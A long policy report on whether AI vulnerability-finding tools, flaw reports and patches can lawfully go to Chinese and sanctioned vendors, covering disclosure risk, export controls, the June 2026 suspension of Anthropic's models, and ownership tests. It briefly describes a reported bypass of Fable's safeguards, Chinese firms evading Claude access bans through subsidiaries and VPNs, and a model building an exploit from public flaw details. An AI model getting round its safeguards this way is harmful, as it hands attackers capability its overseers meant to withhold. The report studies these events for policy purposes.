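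The state gains 80 flaws, which it can use for 58 days before any patch exists. After that, the flaws work only on the 400,000 unpatched cameras, and other attackers can discover them by studying the patch. The patch removes all 100 flaws from the other 600,000 cameras, including 20 that the state might otherwise have used for years.

One good flaw is enough to hijack a camera, so the report's effect depends on whether the state's original 20 flaws included one. If they did, the state could already attack all million cameras, and the 80 new flaws are mostly redundant. From day 60 it can attack only 400,000, 600,000 fewer than before. If its 20 flaws were all minor, the report lets it attack a million cameras for 58 days and 400,000 after that. Counting every flaw equally would show a gain for the state in both cases, because it learns 80 new flaws and loses the use of 20 on most cameras.

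The risk therefore depends on how likely the report is to give the state its first serious flaw. Say that 5 of the 100 flaws let someone take over the camera from the internet, and that the 20 the state knew are a random sample. The chance that it had missed all five is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or about 32 percent. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Flaws the state already knew | New to the state | Chance that it knew none of the 5 serious ones |
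|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 6 | 94 | 73% |
| 20 | 80 | 32% |
| 50 | 50 | 3% |

The rows for 6 and 20 roughly match two studies from 2017, before AI models could do this work. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a secret stockpile in a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that 15 to 20 percent had at least two independent finders within a year. These studies are only a rough guide because they measured how often anyone else found the same flaw, not the share that one government knows.

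Both rates are probably too low today. People who scan the same code with similar models will often find the same flaws, and Google already receives many more duplicate reports than it did in 2023. An intelligence service also looks for serious flaws first, so the flaws it knows are probably not a random sample. The true figure for a popular camera may therefore be closer to the bottom of the table, where reporting gives the state little, while the figure for a cheap camera that nobody has studied could be near the top.

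The 400,000 owners who don't update are probably worse off after the report, because the patch and the published details help criminals as well as the state. Anthropic has written that much of the real-world harm comes from flaws like these, which are public but patched on only some devices. Attacking them has become cheap. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, used public information about two known flaws to build a working attack in eight hours. Kumari reports that this cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's time. These owners would have been in the same danger if someone else had found and published the flaws, but the report may bring that danger forward by months or years.

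The 58 days also depend on an assumption about how quickly the maker patches. If it patches in three weeks, the state gets 19 days. If it never patches, the state can keep using the new flaws on all million cameras, but so can everyone else once the finder publishes the details.

### The same camera maker with a login

Now the camera maker gets the model itself. The maker finds the same 100 flaws, and the ministry still hears about them within two days. The maker's customers may be a little better off than before, since the model can also help with the patches. The maker could get some of that help from Chinese models. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

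Access would add much more offensive capability if the state took over the vendor's login, because it could then scan other companies' products, such as American routers and Japanese cameras. If it scanned ten products with 100 flaws each and already knew 20 of the flaws in each, it would gain 800 new ones. On the same assumptions as before, it would get its first serious flaw in about three of the ten products.

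None of these companies receives a report, so users of the ten products get no patch on day 60, and no deadline requires anyone to publish the details. The state can use the flaws on every device until somebody else finds them or an attack reveals them.

The 800 is too high, though, if China's own models would soon have found many of the same flaws. If GLM-5.3 or its successor would have found 50 of the 80 in each product, Mythos adds 30 per product, or 300 in all. Likewise, the reports about the first camera would give the state only 30 flaws it could not have found by itself. Both numbers shrink as Chinese models improve. Since those models seem to lag most at building attacks, a version of Mythos that finds flaws but won't write exploits would add the least.

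Anthropic might also notice a camera maker uploading other companies' firmware. A rule limiting the model to scanning approved code would prevent most of this misuse if it worked. Without such a rule, the worst-affected products would probably be those whose makers have never had a model like Mythos. Cisco has had months to find and fix flaws in its own routers, while a small router maker in Poland or Taiwan may not have started.

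## What export-control law says about sharing AI security tools

An American company that wants to tell a Chinese camera maker about a flaw can rely on a written exemption. The law is much less clear about whether the company can give the camera maker a login to its AI model. For years the Commerce Department held that using software over the internet was not an export, but in June 2026 it treated access to two Anthropic models as an export for 18 days.

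### What counts as an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian items that also have military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover goods, software and *technology*, meaning information, such as a design, that is needed to develop, produce or use something. Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. Published software is mostly outside the rules, so a programmer in Shenzhen can download American open-source code without anyone applying for an export license.

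An export can also happen inside the United States. If a company in San Jose shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China, called a *deemed export*. The rule wouldn't apply if she had a green card, because permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. The engineer may therefore be allowed to run a program even if she isn't allowed to read its source code.

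A Claude user gets even less than object code, because the model stays on the company's servers and only sends back answers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions on this kind of remote use, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. BIS said such use was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June.

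A model's answers reach the user, and some could be controlled technology. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that each exchange has to be judged separately. Instructions for making a controlled missile part could need a license even if access to the model that wrote them did not. For a model that finds software bugs, the question is whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls information about flaws and exploits.

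### The cybersecurity rule

BIS first proposed controls on hacking tools in 2015, to carry out an agreement among members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. Security researchers objected that they would need licenses just to report flaws across borders. The American government renegotiated with the other members, who agreed on exemptions in 2017, and a revised BIS rule took effect in March 2022.

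The rule is about *intrusion software*, which gets past a device's monitoring or protections to take or change data, or to run an outsider's commands. BIS controls the tools for producing, delivering and commanding intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not individual exploits. Exporting the controlled items to any country except Canada requires a license unless an exception applies.

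The main exception is License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports). It lets companies send controlled security tools to most of the world without applying for a license, but the terms are stricter for rival states. Chinese government users and anyone acting on their behalf generally can't receive the tools under ACE. A private Chinese company can receive them for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. Chinese banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies can receive most of them for other purposes too. ACE doesn't cover Iran or North Korea, and Russia has been under much stricter general controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. An exporter also can't use ACE if it has reason to know that the recipient will break into systems without the owner's permission.

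Vulnerability disclosure has its own exemption, which is simpler than ACE. The controls on technology don't apply when someone reports a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzes it with them, in order to get it fixed. Exchanging the information needed to deal with a cyber incident is also exempt.

A researcher at Anthropic or Google can therefore email the camera maker in Hangzhou a description of the flaw, explain how to trigger it, and discuss with its engineers whether their patch works. She can usually attach a small program that demonstrates the flaw, since BIS doesn't control individual exploits. A toolkit that generates new exploits would be controlled, and she would need to check whether ACE covered it.

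The exemption depends on the recipient's job. A Chinese security company that has no part in fixing the camera might not qualify, but CNCERT/CC, the national response team, arguably would, since it coordinates repairs. The exemption doesn't require the vendor to keep the report secret. Sending the report still seems legal even though the sender knows that Chinese law gives the vendor two days to inform the industry ministry. But if she knew that the report was meant for Chinese military intelligence, a separate rule would apply that requires a license for almost anything sent there. That rule may not cover the Ministry of State Security, the agency that analysts worry about most in this context, because it is a civilian agency.

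The rule could also apply to an AI model designed specially to produce exploits. A general model like Claude would be hard to describe that way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber might come closer, so sending its weights abroad could need a license, but giving a foreign vendor a login doesn't transfer the weights. When Commerce acted against Anthropic in June, it used other legal grounds.

### Eighteen days in June

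Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June 2026. Mythos 5, available only to vetted users, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly warned the government that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

On June 12, Anthropic received an *is-informed letter* from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses these letters to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for named items, and had earlier used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This one required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times'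 *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg story.

Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available. Checking passports at login wouldn't have been enough because, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains, many companies build these models into their own software, so a foreign employee may be using one without logging in to Anthropic. The shutdown also affected the National Security Agency, which was using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) called this the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide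 public use.

The government's reported reasons aren't very consistent. Trump's adviser David Sacks attributed the government's action to the flaw in Fable's safeguards, which he said could make a "cyber weapon" usable, and to Anthropic's refusal to fix it. That would be a reason to fix the safeguards for American users too, since an American criminal could exploit the same flaw. Albergotti reported an unconfirmed suspicion of Chinese access to Mythos. This would better explain why Commerce acted against foreigners and cited a rule about military intelligence, but Anthropic says the subject never came up in its talks with the White House. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny Amazon's role.

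Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that the bypass was serious. The company said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. If that is right, the use that alarmed the government was close to what a camera maker would want the model for. Anthropic also conceded that probably no company can currently make a model whose safeguards resist every bypass.

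In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

For those four days, the exemption for employees made access depend more on a person's employer than on their nationality. As Axios quoted the exemption, a Chinese citizen who worked for a listed American company could use Mythos 5, while a British bank that wasn't on the list could not, even if all its staff were British.

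On June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for future models. Anthropic had also trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

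### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and no court ruled on either. One was section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown sees a problem with the word "technology", which in export law means information needed to make or use some other item. Lutnick never named that item. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had covered only a model's weights, so Commerce had apparently never before claimed control over a model itself.

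The procedure was also in doubt. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that they said section 4817 requires. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, lists all their questions, including whether other companies' models had the same capability. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't need one. His answer covers such letters in general, but it doesn't obviously settle what section 4817 requires, if the members are right that the section has its own procedure.

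The other ground was section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks these models' reported capabilities give BIS a factual basis for this concern. But it found no precedent for applying the section to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, so this looks like the weakest ground for restricting, for example, a law firm in Toronto. A letter that named only China would avoid this objection, which makes the ground much stronger against Chinese vendors.

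Both grounds hold only if giving access to a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the model's technology, and notes that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release. Commerce's best reply is probably that a user who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code.

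That comparison works for a foreign engineer in San Jose but is less useful for one in Hangzhou, because sending object code abroad is still an export. The older argument, that Anthropic sends only answers and keeps the program itself, is better for the engineer in Hangzhou.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Fable might have been exempt as widely disseminated software. This would be hard to argue for Mythos, which only vetted groups could use.

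Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more favorable to the government and calls its legal authority plausible. He separates three things Commerce might be controlling. The model's weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. Particular dangerous answers arguably fit too, as information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. All access to the model fits worst, and Commerce could justify controlling it only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards fail to stop the dangerous answers.

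A restricted-access program makes that easier to show, because the company deliberately loosens the safeguards. If a Chinese vendor were in the program, Commerce wouldn't need to find a jailbreak. The vendor could argue that findings about its own cameras are exempt as vulnerability disclosure, but that argument wouldn't cover an account that could scan a competitor's router.

BIS could make its position more predictable by publishing a control with technical thresholds, so that developers know in advance which models need a license. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, an existing category in the regulations for new technologies. For now, developers have only Kessler's warning, reported by S&P Global, that BIS can restrict a model's distribution if its maker doesn't cooperate. A company that has heard this warning will probably consult the US government before giving a Chinese vendor an account,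 whatever the advisory opinions say.

### A dropped lawsuit and an unfinished bill

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the directive canceled. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case by July 7, so anyone who receives a similar letter will have to argue the matter from the beginning.

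Congress could settle the question of remote use with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill was a response to Chinese companies that rented computing power in foreign data centers to get around the chip controls, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026). But its wording is broad enough to cover AI models. The bill's text, in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's network access to any item under American export jurisdiction if the Commerce secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The access could be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, although under the bill this wouldn't lower the standard for criminal charges. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees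 informed of planned rules but wouldn't need their approval.

Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) lists the last action on the bill as its arrival in the Senate on January 13. At the end of June, Mayer Brown still described it as pending, and the Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it since.

Critics of the June directive cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks this power now, arguing that the House would probably not have voted to grant a power Commerce already had. The inference is reasonable, though legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about existing powers. If the bill became law, Commerce could require a license for the Hangzhou vendor's login without arguing that an answer is an export. It would still have to show that the model is an item under its jurisdiction, which is the other part of Mayer Brown's objection.

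### Vetting people instead of barring nationalities

A ban on foreign users also keeps out many of the people who build the models. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. It recommends that AI companies copy the *technology control plans* of defense contractors and chipmakers, which set out in writing who may see controlled technology and under what conditions.

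BIS expects a technology control plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends that AI companies also log prompts and answers, because ordinary access logs record only who opened which file, and a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

The amount of vetting would depend on the damage an employee could do. For most employees, a check of immigration status and government lists would be enough. People who test unreleased models for hacking skills would get a closer look at their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy the weights or disable safeguards would get the closest look. American arms-export rules already allow something similar. Certain employers can consider "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel or continuing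 business ties, instead of rejecting people for their nationality alone.

California requires employers who hire an outside investigator to tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and offer a copy of the report, which is awkward if the report concerns suspected spying. Just Security suggests that the government do the sensitive checks and give the company only a recommendation. Chinese citizens who need controlled technology for their work usually need individual licenses, and the employer has to keep them away from that work while they wait. But License Exception ACE generally allows deemed exports of security tools to Chinese citizens who aren't acting for a government.

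This kind of vetting could work well for a Chinese engineer at Cisco, because her employer is in California, keeps the logs and can dismiss her, although her relatives in China may still be open to pressure. It would do little for an engineer at the camera maker in Hangzhou. Her job alone would make her fail any test of contacts with China, and even if she were completely trustworthy, her employer would still have to obey Chinese orders.

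A control plan would be more useful at an American contractor that ran the model for the camera maker. The contractor's vetted staff would use the model in the United States, so no foreign person would have access to it, and they would send the findings to the company in Hangzhou as ordinary vulnerability disclosure. A supervised scan might have been legal under the June 12 letter if Anthropic had been able to keep Mythos 5 available to Americans. This is a big legal advantage over giving the vendor a login, though Commerce could restrict such scans in another letter.

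The table applies the rules to an ordinary Chinese firm, meaning a private company that isn't on any American restricted list and has no known military customers. The contents of a patch matter more than who wrote it. The rules don't cover an open-source patch once it is public. BIS doesn't treat an update that the device's owner has authorized as a hacking tool. A patch for closed firmware is usually ordinary software that needs no license for China.

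| Sent to the firm | Allowed under US export rules? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Login to the model | Probably, under the older BIS opinions; no special license requirement is publicly known since June 30, 2026 | A new is-informed letter, the Remote Access Security Act, or answers that are themselves controlled |
| Flaw report | Yes, if it goes to the people who will fix the flaw | Adding a controlled attack tool, or knowing that the report is meant for military intelligence |
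| Patch | Usually | Strong encryption or other controlled code in the patch |

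## Sanctions, entity lists and ownership tests

Hikvision and Dahua, the two biggest Chinese camera makers, are on the *Entity List*, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that may not receive US-controlled items without a license. Reporting a flaw to either company may be illegal, although reporting one to an ordinary Chinese company is legal. Whether a report is legal depends on which list the company is on and sometimes on who owns its shares.

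### What each list forbids

The Treasury Department's list of blocked persons is the strictest. Americans may not do business with anyone on it without permission, and they must freeze any of that person's property they hold. Giving a blocked company a login to an AI model would be a prohibited service, and helping it test a patch probably would be too. Ordinary device makers are rarely on the list, but Treasury has used it against companies it accuses of hacking, such as Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company blocked in January 2025 over a botnet.

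The Entity List restricts only what a company receives. American companies can buy Hikvision cameras without breaking export rules, but they need a license to send Hikvision almost anything those rules cover, including ordinary software that they could send to other Chinese companies without one. Listing also removes most license exceptions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). A listed company therefore can't use the exception that lets other private Chinese companies receive security tools for fixing flaws.

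The Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 law, mostly limits what the department buys. It had 188 companies after the June 2026 update, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. Since June 30 the department generally may not sign contracts with these companies or with companies they control, and a ban on buying from them indirectly follows a year later (Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026)). Private companies may still sell to them, though Holland & Knight (2026) warn that listing makes other restrictions more likely. The FCC's Covered List keeps new models of listed equipment off the American market, but neither list stops anyone from telling a vendor about a flaw.

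| | Treasury's blocked persons | Entity List | FCC Covered List | Defense Department list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | No | Since 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Hikvision | No | Since 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Dahua | No | Since 2019 | Yes | Added in 2022 |
| ZTE | No | Removed in 2017 | Yes | Apparently not |
| Kaspersky | Twelve executives, but not the company | Since 2024 | Yes | Covers only Chinese companies |

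The Entity List entries have probably not changed recently. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts only one removal in 2025 and no changes in the first half of 2026. The Defense Department's list changes more often. The department added TP-Link in June, though the effect depends on whether the entry covers the Chinese or the Californian company of that name.

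The lists are a poor guide to which vendors might misuse a flaw report. Commerce listed Hikvision and Dahua over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and Huawei over alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. ZTE admitted to violating those sanctions, but Commerce took it off the Entity List after a settlement. An American researcher can therefore email a flaw report to ZTE under the ordinary rules but might need a license to send the same email to Dahua, even though both companies have to pass the flaw on to Beijing. Of the five companies, only Kaspersky is on the Entity List for reasons related to hacking, since Commerce accused it of helping Russian cyber intelligence.

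### An exemption for Huawei

The US Commerce Department has made an exception for flaw reports to Huawei. When it added the company to the Entity List in May 2019, it issued a temporary license that let American companies support existing Huawei networks, supply patches for phones already in use and tell Huawei about flaws in its products. The license expired in August 2020, but Commerce made the exemption for flaw reports permanent. ZTE received a similar one-month allowance in 2018, while Commerce was punishing it for breaking a settlement with the department.

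The exemption is narrow. It covers information about flaws in Huawei's own products, but not a patch or a login. The information must also come from research that helps keep existing networks and equipment secure. On a literal reading, the exemption wouldn't cover a flaw in a router that Huawei hasn't started selling, even though a fix would do the most good before the router goes on sale.

Hikvision and Dahua have no such exemption. The general rule on vulnerability disclosure lifts only the special controls on hacking technology, and sending even ordinary technology to companies on the Entity List may require a license. A lawyer could argue that a description of a mistake in Hikvision's own code isn't controlled technology, but Commerce doesn't seem to have settled the question publicly. A researcher could avoid the licensing question by publishing the flaw, because published information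 is outside the rules, but then attackers would learn about the flaw before Hikvision had a patch.

No one appears to have been punished for reporting a flaw to a listed company, but penalties in other cases are large enough to worry a company's lawyers. The American company Cadence Design Systems faced penalties and forfeitures of $140 million after selling chip-design tools to an alias of a listed Chinese military university. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software for Huawei. BIS said Bosch's small export-control team had lacked the expertise and resources to deal with a new rule. Bosch made the products in Germany, but with American equipment, so even a European security company might want legal advice before it helps a listed vendor.

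Under the older BIS opinions, giving Hikvision a login to the model might not be an export, so the Entity List might not forbid it. But each finding the model returned would be information about a flaw, just like an emailed report, and would raise the same problem.

The simplest solution would be to give Hikvision and Dahua the same exemption as Huawei. According to BIS's 2025 rule, the committee in charge of the Entity List can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to change an existing entry, so the Defense Department could block the change alone. BIS could instead issue another temporary license. No one seems to have publicly proposed either option for these two companies. An exemption limited to flaws in the companies' own products would give China little offensive capability and would benefit American owners of their cameras.

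### Counting shares

A listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name, so the government also has to decide which related companies a listing covers. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, treats a company as blocked if blocked owners together hold 50 percent or more of it, even if the company itself isn't listed.

The Commerce Department traditionally restricted only the companies it named and branches that weren't legally separate from them. In September 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted Treasury's ownership test in the *Affiliates Rule*, which would extend the same restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by parties on the Entity List. If the owners had different license terms, the strictest would apply to the whole company.

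The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, following trade talks with China (Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025)). On November 5, 2026, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the extension to a trade truce in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths. Whether Commerce restricts a camera maker's Dutch subsidiary may therefore depend on negotiations over rare earths. The rule will take effect again in January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again.

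Suppose a Chinese company owns 50 percent of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60 percent of a Polish camera maker. If the Chinese company is blocked, its 50 percent stake is enough to block the holding company. Treasury then counts the holding company as a blocked owner with 60 percent of the camera maker, so the camera maker is blocked too. Treasury doesn't multiply the two stakes, which would give the Chinese company 30 percent of the camera maker, below the 50 percent threshold. The Affiliates Rule works the same way for companies on the Entity List.

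| Test | Dutch holding company | Polish camera maker |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury, if the Chinese company is blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Commerce now, if the Chinese company is on the Entity List | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| Commerce, if the Affiliates Rule returns | Restricted | Restricted |
| Defense Department, if the Chinese company is on its list | No contracts if the Chinese company controls it | No contracts if the Chinese company controls it |
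| Anthropic | Allowed, unless the Chinese company controls it | Allowed, unless the Chinese company controls it |
| OpenAI's country list | Allowed | Allowed |

A small change in ownership can reverse the result. If the Chinese company sold 1 percent of the holding company and kept 49, neither European company would be blocked, even if the Chinese company still chose the managers. If another blocked owner bought that 1 percent, blocked owners would together hold 50 percent again, and both European companies would be blocked.

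While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, an American researcher could probably report a camera flaw to a Dutch subsidiary of Hikvision if the subsidiary were a separate legal company and not itself on the list. That would help if the Dutch engineers could fix the flaw. If they had to send the report to Hangzhou, they might need a license, and the researcher could also be liable if she knew they would send it there.

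Restoring the rule would make reports harder to send. Exporters can be liable even if they didn't know a listed company owned the recipient. If they don't know how large a listed owner's stake is, they have to find out, find an exception or apply for a license. A researcher who finds a flaw in an obscure brand of camera would have to investigate the maker's shareholders before emailing the company. BIS expected the Entity List part of the rule to add only about 170 license applications a year, which may mean most exporters would stop dealing with affected companies rather than apply.

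### The AI companies' own rules

Anthropic can refuse a company that isn't on any government list. Its September 2025 rule bars organizations, wherever they operate, if they are more than 50 percent owned by companies from countries where it doesn't offer its products, or if their ownership otherwise puts them under control from those countries. A joint venture in which a Chinese company holds exactly half is therefore not automatically barred, but Anthropic could still refuse it if it thought the Chinese partner was in control. Treasury would block the same venture if the Chinese owner were under blocking sanctions.

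Besides citing state pressure and distillation, Anthropic said that these companies could use its models to compete with trusted technology companies from the United States and allied countries. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* reported an expected cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which was probably a few percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $5 billion at the time. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked in China for 15 years, expected the immediate commercial effect to be modest because many of these companies had already chosen Chinese models.

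OpenAI lists the countries where customers may use its models through its programming interface, and says it may block accounts that connect from anywhere else. The list includes Singapore but not China or Russia. In July 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had confirmed selling AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales are legal, even though the parent companies are all on the Defense Department's list. OpenAI said it didn't think nationality alone should decide who gets access, according to *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (The News International, 2026). It had also cut off some users linked to Alibaba.

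These were sales of ordinary services, so they don't show that OpenAI would admit the same subsidiaries to Daybreak, its restricted-access program. But a Chinese router maker's Singapore office could apply without breaking OpenAI's country rule. The same office would be ineligible at Anthropic because its owner is Chinese.

### Who gets around the tests

Companies can evade even a strict ownership rule. Staff at the Chinese companies Ant and ByteDance reportedly reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries, Microsoft's cloud service and VPNs, which hide a user's location. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Anthropic responded by improving its detection systems and closing accounts. A company can also hide its owners behind layers of shell companies. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Expands Chinese Military Company List*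 (2026) raises this problem with the Defense Department's list. Vetting for a restricted program should catch more of this than ordinary sign-up, because reviewers can demand documents and reject anyone who won't supply them.

Control without majority ownership is harder to define. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes that the Affiliates Rule would not automatically cover a company that a listed party runs through board seats or management rights. BIS treats large minority stakes and shared directors as warning signs that call for more checks. Anthropic's broader wording about control could cover a company run this way. Anthropic also needs that wording to cover a company that a Chinese citizen owns personally, since its 50 percent figure counts only stakes held by companies.

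None of the US government's ownership tests measures whether a foreign government can legally compel a company to act. A small router maker in Shenzhen with no shareholders on a sanctions or entity list would pass both Treasury's test and the Affiliates Rule, even though Beijing can give it orders. Anthropic's rule is closer to the risk of giving a company tool access because it is based on which government has power over the company's owners.

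### Who gets caught needlessly

Anthropic's rule also excludes companies that write and patch software in allied countries. Kunlun, based in Beijing, has owned most of the Norwegian browser company Opera for years, and Geely, based in Hangzhou, owns most of Sweden's Volvo Cars. As written, the rule bars both Opera and Volvo from using Claude to check their code, unless Anthropic has made unannounced exceptions. Hundreds of millions of people use Opera's browsers, so a serious flaw in one could do as much harm as a flaw in many of the products that the Glasswing partners are checking. Kunlun could demand the findings, but Opera's engineers are mostly in Europe, and many of the flaws they found would be in Chromium, the open-source Google code on which Opera builds its browsers. Google can already scan Chromium with Mythos.

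The Affiliates Rule has a partial remedy for this. A subsidiary could ask to be excluded from its parent's entry, and BIS could agree if it found no significant risk that the subsidiary would pass items to the parent. BIS expected about 30 such requests a year for the Entity List. Anthropic's announcement of its ban doesn't mention any way to appeal.

An appeal process could work well for Opera. The company might be able to show that its security team and servers are in Norway, that nobody at Kunlun can see the findings, and that its engineers can release patches without help from Beijing. A Dutch subsidiary of Hikvision would find it much harder to meet those conditions if only the engineers in Hangzhou could fix the cameras.

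## Open-source maintainers in sanctioned countries

At least 30 ready-made software packages at the US Defense Department contain fast-glob, a small open-source library that one man near Moscow maintains. The department can refuse to buy Hikvision cameras, but it can't separate foreign code from American code as easily, because a single program may use hundreds of open-source components and the people who assemble it often don't know where the maintainers live.

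### Three Russian projects

Fast-glob is a JavaScript tool that finds files whose names match a pattern. Nextgov/FCW's *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* (2025) reported that more than 5,000 projects used it and that it was downloaded about 70 million times a week. Today's General Counsel's *Department of Defense is Relying on Russian-Maintained Node.js Tool* (2025) gives 79 million. Many of these downloads come from automated systems fetching the same package again, so neither figure shows how many people depend on it.

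Fast-glob's only maintainer, Denis Malinochkin, works for the Russian internet company Yandex. The American security company Hunted Labs warned that someone could use the package to secretly take data out of military systems. Hunted Labs had not spoken to Malinochkin before publishing and had found no ties between him and any hacking group, according to Briefly's *DoD reportedly relies on utility written by Russian*. Malinochkin replied that nobody had ever asked him to tamper with fast-glob.

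Three months earlier, Hunted Labs had raised a similar alarm about easyjson, which helps programs written in the Go language exchange data. Hunted Labs' *The Russian Open Source Project That We Can’t Live Without* says that Moscow developers at the internet company VK appear to control easyjson completely, and that US government systems and Fortune 500 companies use it. Tech Newsday's *Russian-Controlled Open Source Tool Raises Alarms Over U.S. Cybersecurity* (2025) reported that nobody had found any vulnerabilities in easyjson. Hunted Labs found the package while checking a customer's software for foreign influence with its own product, so it has a commercial interest in such alarms.

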